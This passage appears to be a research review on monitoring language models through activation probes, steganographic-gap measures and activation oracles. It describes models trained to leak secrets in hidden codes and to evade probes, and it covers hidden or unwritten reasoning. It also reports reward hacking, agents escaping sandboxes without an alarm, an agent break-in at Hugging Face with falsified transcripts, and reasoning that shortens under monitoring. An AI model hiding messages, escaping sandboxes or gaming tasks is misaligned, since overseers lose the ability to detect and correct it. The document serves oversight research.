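Each probe missed a different model, so together they detected all five. The more flexible decoder was no better overall. Using both also raises the false positive rate, to nearly 10% if their errors are independent. An organization would usually need to compare a suspect model with one fine-tuned for innocent reasons, such as quoting details from documents more accurately. The 5% false positive rate may not hold for such a model, because the threshold comes from the unmodified model.

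Westphal and colleagues also found that further training can let a tampered model evade both probes while still leaking secrets. They restored detection by changing the prompts while keeping the same probes. The new prompts all used one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", and varied only the topic.

Their explanation resembles the case of the two neurons whose joint activity carried a bit that neither carried alone. If a secret shows up in the activations only in combination with incidental details of the prompt's wording, there is no consistent pattern across many wordings for a probe to detect. When the wording stays fixed, the pattern is consistent, and even a linear probe can read it.

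They tested this by gradually replacing varied prompts with template prompts in batches of 2,000. As the share of template prompts rose, the secrets became more readable in the evasive models, and both probes could again separate all five from the originals. They ran the unmodified models on the same prompts, which makes it unlikely that repetitive prompts make any secret easier to read. The evasive models kept leaking secrets accurately, so the template had not switched the behaviour off.

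In this rare case, a theory of why a decoder missed a signal led to a way to detect it again. But the work covers only one kind of attack, and the researchers knew what the evasive models were doing because they had made them.

### The probes were given the answers

The researchers trained all these probes on examples whose secrets they already knew. They put each secret in the prompt, recorded the activations and trained the probe to find the secret in them. Training the second kind of probe in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* did not require the code, but it still required the secrets.

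This may be acceptable for an audit before a model goes into use. An organization worried about leaked passwords can invent a thousand of them, put them in prompts and compare the suspect model with the original. It needs access to both models' activations. The prompts must also contain the kind of secret the model was trained to leak, in a form that triggers the leak, so a model that leaks only account numbers might pass a test that uses passwords.

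The method is much less useful for catching a single message in a live conversation, especially if the model came up with the message's content. Nobody would then have a list of true secrets to train on, and the message might be about something no auditor had thought of. Finding information without labels is a separate problem. The results so far show that linear probes can often read a hidden message when someone already knows what it might be.

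### What a text is worth to someone with the code

Anwar and colleagues avoid the need for a description of innocent text by measuring what a text lets different readers do. Two readers attempt the same task, with and without the text. The receiver knows the code. The sentinel is an ordinary reader with similar abilities who doesn't. For each, the usable information in the text is the improvement it brings, and the steganographic gap is the difference:

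gap = receiver's improvement − sentinel's improvement

Suppose a model writes a travel report, and two readers, the receiver and the sentinel, try to guess which of two suppliers a company will choose. Each is right half the time without the report, but reading it raises the receiver's accuracy to 90% and the sentinel's to 60%.

| Reader | Without the report | With the report | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
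| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points. Dividing it by the receiver's 40-point improvement gives a normalized gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the receiver's improvement from the report is unavailable to the sentinel.

Now suppose the sentinel could have reached 80% with more time. Its improvement would be 30 points and the gap only 10 points, or 0.25 after normalizing. Most of the apparent steganography would disappear, even though the text is the same. An experiment measures only how well each reader did, which may fall short of the best performance the definition requires.

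Anwar and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They trained a version of Qwen3-30B to hide a sign of the applicant's nationality in its summaries of loan applications. In this artificial data set, nationality determined whether the application succeeded, and the finances alone predicted the outcome about 70% of the time. A receiver trained on the hidden sign was right every time. The sentinel, trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries, was right 68.2% of the time on ordinary summaries, so a gap of about 0.3 between the two was to be expected.

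For four of the six codes they tried, the gap was indeed between 0.27 and 0.34. For another it was 0.52, because the sentinel's accuracy had dropped to 47.8%. The summaries in that set were long and full of hedges, unlike the short lists the sentinel had learned from, and it approved applications almost regardless of the finances. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2% and the gap fell to about 0.35. Roughly a third of the measured gap had therefore come from the sentinel's difficulty with an unfamiliar style.

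For the sixth code, the gap stayed near 0.5 even after rewriting. Its summaries also contained invented problems, such as a missing credit history, that the receiver had learned to ignore. In this case the sentinel's low score reflected a real feature of the text, so a low score needs investigation before anyone corrects for it.

The results of other tests roughly matched the theory. In models trained to reason in private codewords, the normalized gap was close to zero when the two readers were the same model and 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of the codewords. Giving the sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, and its written reasoning showed it increasingly inferring what the codewords meant. A weak sentinel could produce a negative gap on plain text because it started from a lower score and had more room to improve.

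The choice of task matters as much as the choice of reader. In one experiment, a cipher scrambled the words of a model's reasoning but left the numbers unchanged. The gap was near zero for finding the answer to a mathematics problem, but large for noticing remarks about being tested. An auditor who used only the mathematics task would have concluded that nothing was hidden.

A more familiar defence is to have another model paraphrase the text to try to remove any hidden message. Light paraphrasing left five of the six signs in the loan summaries largely or wholly intact. Heavy paraphrasing disrupted four of them but distorted the content of 16% of the summaries, in one case by turning annual expenses into monthly ones. If the reader performs worse after paraphrasing, the cause could therefore be the loss of either a hidden message or accurate facts.

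Measuring the steganographic gap doesn't require access to activations, and the gap can be positive even when the text is statistically perfect. But the measure misses a message whose effects appear only after the test, and a receiver can shrink the gap by deliberately underperforming. As with the probes, someone must decide in advance what the hidden information might be about.

### How much can models hide unaided?

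Researchers trained most of the models above to hide things. Whether ordinary models can hide things when merely asked depends on whether they are passing on a message or reasoning in secret. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared the two in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. In the first task, the model was given values and hid them in an answer on another subject. In the second, it had to calculate the values step by step, using the hidden values as its working notes.

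With instructions and two examples, several leading models could accurately hide values they were given without a text monitor flagging the text. When they had to calculate the values, they typically got the first few right and did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the models worked out the first few steps internally and wrote down the results, without reading the hidden values back. Fine-tuned models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn hidden messages, and some never learned it.

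Of the nine untrained models, only GPT-5.5 succeeded. On a task whose answers contain many arbitrary choices, it kept track of a hidden value over 24 steps and gave the right final answer 92% of the time. Without written working it scored 46%, about the same as guessing. The strongest models were tested only with instructions and examples, so the results may understate what they could learn. Answers by AI agents also contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

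Researchers usually judge whether a model has hidden a message in text by whether a second model can recover it, but this test can undercount hidden messages. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,200 texts in which Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash had tried to hide a message on request. In 168 of these texts, the second model failed to recover the message, but a simple program could reconstruct it.

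In 706 texts, the program found the message in a form that the instructions had not specified, and 675 of these texts came from Gemini. The program's original version had missed those forms, and Tailor and colleagues added them after examining the texts. As a check, they searched 1,500 texts for unrelated messages in the same forms and found none. The program was given each message in advance, which makes its task much easier than a monitor's. On one set of 158 texts with messages in unspecified forms, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A text monitor built on GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore have missed most of these messages.

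Decoders also reported messages that were no longer there. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original in 44 cases and the altered version in four. Gemini may have been filling in the likelier word, so a decoder's correct answer doesn't prove that it read the message from the text.

A capable model may have less need to hide messages in its text. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Recent models are also better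 at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. When a model works a problem out internally, its text contains no message to decode, and the intermediate steps exist only in its activations.

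## When monitors fail in practice, is an unread channel the cause?

Google DeepMind uses activation monitors on its Gemini models, but the error rates it has published come from tests. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide whether a prompt asked for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because many harmless prompts look similar, such as requests to explain how a famous data breach happened. For comparison, they asked Gemini models to classify the same prompts from their text.

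| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 47.6% | 1.05% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 14.2% | 1.01% | 8.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, learned weights over all tokens | 10.0% | 43.4% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Nonlinear probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
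| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.0% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The overall error also covers very long prompts and conversations. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare in real traffic. By this measure, the windowed probe came close to the text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than for either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

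*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes for a different problem, reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing what was asked, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks for AI agents. In typical cases, a model reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory when the instructions said to work it out.

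Goodfire compared average activations on simple coding examples and found a direction associated with reward hacking. The same direction responded strongly to web pages about cheating, including one about computers designed to do well only on speed tests. Probes built to detect this signal caught cases that monitors of written reasoning had missed, so a single direction in the activations was enough to reveal them.

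### Why activation monitors matter more now

AISI defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues called written reasoning the most informative source for monitors and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They concluded that probes and other methods that look inside a model were promising but "not yet mature enough to compensate".

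In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that the decline in monitorability had begun, in some respects faster than they had expected. Wang, Low and colleagues link part of the problem to how developers build and train models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that predict text better can reason more without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, can give models more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

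One of AISI's experiments shows how much a monitor can miss when it can't read a model's written reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. The models included a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

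Models may also write less when they know someone is reading. The same news report mentions an OpenAI test in which agents' written reasoning became much shorter after they learned of a monitor.

A second monitor is most valuable when the first one works badly. Suppose a text monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, an activation monitor misses 25%, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 2.5%. If the text monitor misses 60% instead, together they miss 15%, even though the activation monitor hasn't changed. Halving the activation monitor's miss rate would then prevent six times as many failures as before.

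### When nobody was reading

Most of the documented failures below have simpler explanations than an unread channel. The simplest is that no monitor was running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

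The investigators included METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it assessed. Henry found no mention of activations in the reports by METR and OpenAI. METR couldn't query the main model afterwards, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. They therefore couldn't run the model again on the saved text, which would normally reveal activations that nobody had recorded. The incident provides no evidence about what an activation monitor would have caught.

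### Old thresholds on new models

After a model update, a probe can still read its signal but flag far too many prompts, or far too few. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on 16 updates to public models. They trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probe and threshold to the updated model.

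In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by about 95%. These two cases were the most extreme:

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base version to instruction-following version | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

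AUROC barely changed, so the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. This makes it unlikely that the drop from 73.8% to 36.5% happened because the new version represented harm in a form the probe couldn't read.

Adding the same amount to every score can raise a monitor's false positive rate without changing its AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, the same threshold flags about 15% of harmless prompts. AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

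Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new mean and spread, then checked whether this reproduced the new false positive rate. The rate had changed in 22 of their 63 preregistered tests, and in 17 of those 22 the adjusted scores gave a rate within a factor of 1.5 of the true one.

Shire and Kim corrected the false positive rate without new labels. They ran known harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold that 1% of them reached. This brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, including the one where the rate had risen to 15.12%. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which Duan had used to restore probes' ability to rank examples, was less reliable for correcting the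 false positive rate. One realignment method left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine comparisons, and another did so in six.

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. If an update had moved the information into a form the monitor could not read, the monitor would have given harmful and harmless prompts similar scores, and AUROC would have dropped towards 0.5. Shire and Kim can therefore reject an unread channel as the cause of these changes.

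The results don't explain why the probes missed harmful prompts before any update. On one of the two sets of prompts, the probes initially caught only about 40% of the harmful ones. Those misses could come from ambiguous prompts, mistaken labels, averaging over tokens or a format that a linear probe can't read.

### Loops that began without warning

A monitor may also fail because the activations do not yet contain the information it is meant to detect. Language models sometimes repeat a passage until they reach their length limit. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether linear probes could warn of this repetition before it began.

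The researchers used three models and collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked those marks in the test data. The researchers trained the probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before each loop. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm.

| Model | Loops detected | First alarm came before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median first alarm |
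|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

On Mistral, the probe detected loops almost perfectly, but usually only after they had started. It flagged 3.1% of the 256 tokens before a loop and 4.7% of earlier tokens, so its alarms did not become more frequent as the loop approached. On Apertus, the figures were 18.6% and 6.3%, but part of this apparent warning may reflect response length, because most healthy responses had ended by the time loops typically began.

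The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the result on Mistral. De Negri and colleagues trained probes on every layer except the lowest and chose the layer whose probe flagged the most tokens just before loops in separate validation data. The choice of layer did matter on Apertus, where the best layer gave seven times as much warning as the worst, even though every layer had an AUROC above 0.96.

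A good test for a signal in a less convenient format would use a decoder that can combine numbers nonlinearly and use earlier tokens. De Negri and colleagues came close to this by adding small sets of trainable weights to a copy of the model's layers, up to and including the one the probe read, and training those weights together with the probe. The copied layers include attention, so they can combine information across tokens.

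The adapted probes still gave little warning of loops in Mistral. With the best one, the first alarm came before the loop in 39% of cases, but the median alarm came 44 tokens after the loop began. The probe flagged 22.0% of tokens just before loops, close to the 21.3% it flagged earlier. These results make a hidden but readable warning less likely, but they don't rule out that another decoder could find one.

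There may have been no warning to find, because the models chose each token partly at random. A loop could depend on a token the model had not yet chosen, and then no decoder could reliably predict it. One could test this by restarting the model many times from a point shortly before a loop, with new random choices each time. If nearly every run led to a loop, the text so far had settled the outcome, and a better decoder might detect that. If only a few runs did, there was little to detect. De Negri and colleagues come closest to separating these possibilities with their adapted probes, but they conclude only that the signal on Mistral may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

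### Too few examples, or the wrong ones

A probe for a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary examples to learn from but only a handful of confirmed bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how well probes work in this situation. The probes had to recognize spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b in one task, and dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B in the other. An answer was dishonest if the model, under pressure, contradicted the correct answer it had given when asked neutrally.

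With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negative examples worked better than training on only as many negatives as positives. Averaged over the five best probes, AUROC rose by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the improvement in AUROC almost disappeared.

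For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the set with these helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, and it increased detection at a 1% false positive rate by 10.4 points. Making the set 10 or 20 times as large hurt performance, perhaps because the probes learned the style of the generated emails.

These improvements came from changing only the training examples, so a shortage of examples must have caused some of the earlier misses. A researcher can distinguish a shortage from an unread channel by adding more labelled examples. If the misses keep falling, the probe needed more data. If they level off while another decoder trained on the same examples catches more, the format of the information becomes a more plausible cause.

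Tyagi and Heimersheim have good evidence that examples mattered in their tasks, but their results don't show how far this applies to subtler misbehaviour. Spam is an easy concept for modern language models, and they kept only examples where the model seemed to know the right answer. They also read only one layer of each model, so they can't tell whether other layers held information that the probe lacked.

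A large training set can still be unrepresentative. When De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from two sources they had left out of training, the linear probe for Llama still detected almost every loop, but its first alarm came before the loop in only 20% of cases, down from 59%. The early signal might look different on those prompts, or the loops there might be less predictable. Training a new linear probe on the same layer with examples from the new sources would help distinguish these explanations. If the new probe warned early, the information had been there in a linear format, and the original probe had missed it because of its training data.

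### What more powerful decoders found

An unread channel is a more convincing explanation when a more powerful decoder catches cases that a linear probe misses. For a fair comparison, both should use the same activations and training examples, and have the same false positive rate. Several tests on language models come close to this comparison, but none clearly shows that the probe missed cases because the information was in a nonlinear format.

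Kramár and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe with learned token weights did modestly better on short attacks than a linear probe that averaged over all tokens, missing 10.0% of attacks instead of 13.7%. The nonlinear probe also raised fewer false alarms, so a looser threshold can't explain the difference. But it both transforms each activation nonlinearly and gives some tokens more weight than others, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

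The way a probe combines tokens made a much larger difference. Both linear probes flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts, but the one that averaged over all tokens missed 47.6% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and the one that took the highest running average missed 14.2%. On very long prompts, the gap was even wider:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
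|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Nonlinear, learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Nonlinear, best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

On long attacks, the linear probe with the running average did well and the nonlinear probe with learned weights did badly, the opposite of what one would expect if the signal had mainly been in a nonlinear format. A weighted sum could read the signal in individual tokens, but combining scores over the whole prompt diluted it. This resembles the spike count that discarded timing, although here the token-by-token scores were available before they were averaged.

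The running average raised many false alarms. The windowed nonlinear probe avoided most of them while catching 97% of long attacks, so its nonlinear step may help distinguish an attack from a harmless discussion of security. The probe also uses learned weights within each window, which could have the same effect. Comparing it with a linear probe that uses the same windows and weights, at the same false positive rate, would show how much the nonlinear step adds.

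Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly about the text, missed only half as many of the stories as the windowed probe that read the same model's activations. This may be because the model works out that a story contains an attack only when someone asks. But much of the relevant information seems to have been in the activations without the question, since the researchers had checked that these prompts led to harmful responses, and a linear probe with the running average caught 86% of them.

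The adapted probes in the loop experiment gave a larger gain by one measure. On Apertus, the ordinary linear probe flagged 18.6% of the last 256 tokens before a loop, while the best adapted probe flagged 57.7%, with slightly fewer false alarms on healthy responses. But the share of loops with an early first alarm rose only from 66% to 72%. The adapted probe also flagged 39.9% of tokens further back, versus 6.3% for the linear probe.

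De Negri and colleagues suggest that the adapted probe may predict long in advance that a response will end in a loop. Some of its extra flags could reflect text that was already repetitive, since basic counts of repeated words over long windows flagged 21 to 23% of the last 256 tokens. The extra weights can also compute new features from the text, so the gain doesn't prove that the original activations contained information about the coming loop that the linear probe had missed. The same doubt applies to Wu and Shomali's add-on for reading the key-value cache.

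Westphal and colleagues' linear and nonlinear probes each missed one secret-leaking model that the other detected, so a more flexible probe doesn't always detect more.

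## How can one search for information whose format is unknown?

When a linear probe fails, researchers should question its labels first, because they are easy to change. In the Othello experiment that Lee and colleagues describe, new labels were enough to make a linear probe work. If no set of labels helps, the information may be in a format that a weighted sum can't extract. Researchers can then try a more flexible decoder, ask a second language model to describe the activations, or disturb the activations and see what changes.

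### Adding products, units and attention

A quadratic probe adds products of pairs of numbers to the linear probe's weighted sum:

s = b + (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …) + (v₁₁h₁² + v₁₂h₁h₂ + …)

A quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of numbers, can detect a feature that is present when two numbers, each +1 or −1, have the same sign. Their product is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they don't. A cubic probe also uses products of three numbers, and so on. The difficulty is the number of products. An activation with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million products of pairs, so a quadratic probe would need about 2,000 times as many weights as a linear one.

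Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, keep the number down by squaring a limited set of weighted sums instead:

λ₁(u₁·h)² + λ₂(u₂·h)² + …

In the example with two signs, a single squared term is enough, since (h₁ + h₂)² is 4 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. Oldfield and colleagues trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added the higher terms one at a time, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when a prompt is clearly harmless or clearly harmful. On a data set with many disguised attacks, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10%, though only for particular models and categories of harm. The activations were first averaged over all tokens, so the extra terms could not treat one token's activation differently from another's.

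A polynomial can read only the formats that its degree allows. Suppose a model stores two yes/no features as h = z₁ + 2z₂. Then z₁ is present when h is 1 or 3 and absent when h is 0 or 2. A score that is positive only when z₁ is present has to change sign three times as h increases, which requires a cubic. With a third feature added as 4z₃, reading z₁ requires a polynomial of degree seven. With a small neural network, the engineer doesn't have to choose a degree. The network computes many weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results using a second set of weights. With enough units it can approximate almost any relationship, but it needs enough examples to find the right one.

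Attention over tokens addresses a different problem, not knowing where in a text the information is. An attention probe learns one set of weights for picking out the relevant tokens and another for reading them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used such probes to predict which of four answers a model would eventually choose, from activations recorded partway through its written reasoning. The attention probes succeeded, while ordinary linear probes did little better than chance across layers and positions.

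The linear probes seem to have failed because no single token reliably held the answer. A nonlinear format doesn't explain why attention probes did better, because they still read the tokens they select with a weighted sum. Attention doesn't always help. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attention probes trained on balanced data came close to a plain average on short texts but did substantially worse on longer ones.

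### Reading the model or solving the task

An activation often contains nearly everything about the text that produced it. A large enough decoder could recover the text and classify it as deceptive or honest, even if the model had never represented deception. The decoder might still be a useful monitor, but its success would be weak evidence about what the model represents, and it could miss deception that the text alone doesn't reveal.

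*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label test for this. In the real task, a probe used activations from ELMo, an older language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be number 17, for example, and the probe could learn that only by memorising it. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

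| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Cutting it to 10 units removed much of its capacity to memorise but barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second, where the identity of each word was probably harder to read.

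Critics have objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that real language, unlike the control task, doesn't give a word like "love" the same label everywhere, so the best solution to the control task is a pure memoriser. A probe could be good at memorising and still not solve the real task by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports such a case. A probe built from a whole language model scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective of the probes, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that conveys the labels to someone who already has the activations. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule to reach its accuracy.

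A good control for a monitor should let a probe use only the shortcut that the engineer is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predicted whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would rescue a failed answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An engineer with a deception probe could similarly shuffle the labels among messages on the same topic. If a probe trained on the shuffled labels did just as well, the original had probably learned to detect the topic.

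### Usable information

Shannon's measure of information ignores how hard the information is to extract. By this measure, an intercepted message in a cipher that is breakable in principle contains full information about the enemy's plans, even if nobody who has the message can break the cipher. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract. V could be all linear probes, for example, or all neural networks of a certain size.

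Each decoder gives a probability to every possible answer. Its penalty on one example is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a probability of 1 costs nothing and a probability of ½ costs 1 bit. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any decoder in the family can reach when it sees the activation X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the improvement:

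I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For the two signs, an ordinary linear probe that turns its score into a smoothly rising probability can't do better than answering "50%" every time, so usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the family of probes also includes products of two numbers, the best penalty falls to practically zero and usable information rises to 1 bit, even though the activations are the same.

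The amount of usable information depends on the exact family of probes. A linear probe with a threshold can output one probability above the threshold and another below it. If the threshold separates the case of two positive signs from the other three, the probe can assign a match a probability of 1 above it and 1/3 below it. Its average penalty is then ¾ × 0.92 ≈ 0.69 bits, so this family can use 0.31 bits.

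Unlike Shannon information about the input, usable information can increase from one layer to the next, just as it does when someone deciphers a message. This makes it suitable for a search, in which an engineer gives the same activations and labels to increasingly flexible families of probes, from linear to quadratic to small networks, and sees where usable information jumps. A jump at the quadratic step suggests that the format depends on pairs of numbers. The engineer has to measure the penalty on new examples, because a flexible family can memorise old ones. The uncertainty in the measurement typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

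The steganographic gap applies the same idea to two readers of a text. In both cases, someone has to say beforehand what Y is.

### Decoders that answer in words

A decoder that could describe an activation in plain language would remove the need for a list of labels. There are two main designs.

An Activation Oracle is a copy of a language model with further training. Its prompt contains a question in ordinary words and some placeholder tokens, where the software inserts activations from the model under study. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains the oracle on questions with known answers. The oracle has to classify the text, say which tokens came before or after the activation, or answer questions about a system prompt it can't see. The hope is that an oracle trained this way can also answer other questions.

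Oracles can, to some extent, read kinds of information that their training left out. An oracle in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) scored between 84% and 93% on three kinds of classification it had not been trained on, where guessing would score 50%. Other tests use models that have learned a secret word and learned not to say it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva report that an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases for one group of such models. It often succeeded even when the models were writing fixed text that gave no clue.

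*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders that need no questions or answers. Each consists of two copies of the model, trained together. The first copy receives an activation and writes a short explanation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. The first copy earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. Before this stage, both copies are trained on another model's summaries of the text, which keeps the explanations in readable English. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

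Their best result came from a problem nobody had a label for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English next to replies still in the original language.

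The explanations also contain many false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the explanations to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

### Whose knowledge does the description convey?

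A fluent description may reflect the input text or the decoder's own knowledge, and so reveal little about the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier kinds of plain-language decoder, one with special training and one without. On a common set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, the trained decoder answered 64% correctly from Llama's activations, and so did the same model given only the text. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, 68% against 61%. These questions therefore could not establish whether the decoders learned anything from the activations beyond the text.

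Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. The model learned them, but both decoders scored zero on every category of question about its activations. When the trained decoder had also learned the facts, it got 15 to 33% right, depending on the category. It also got 12 to 45% right when reading a model that had never learned them. A faithful decoder would have scored zero there, so the answers must have come from the decoder's own training on the facts.

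These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and came before natural language autoencoders. The secret-word results show that some later decoders do convey more than the text. But training an oracle on a model with a secret can weaken that ability. Bersia and Gaintseva trained new oracles on the activations of models with a secret word, hoping to make them specialists. Accuracy fell from 94% to 71% when an oracle read a model with a different secret, and to 35% when it read a model with the same secret it had trained on. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle. The oracle may learn to ignore a signal present in every training example because such a signal never helps to answer any one question. An oracle trained on a model with a constant hidden goal might learn to ignore that goal for the same reason.

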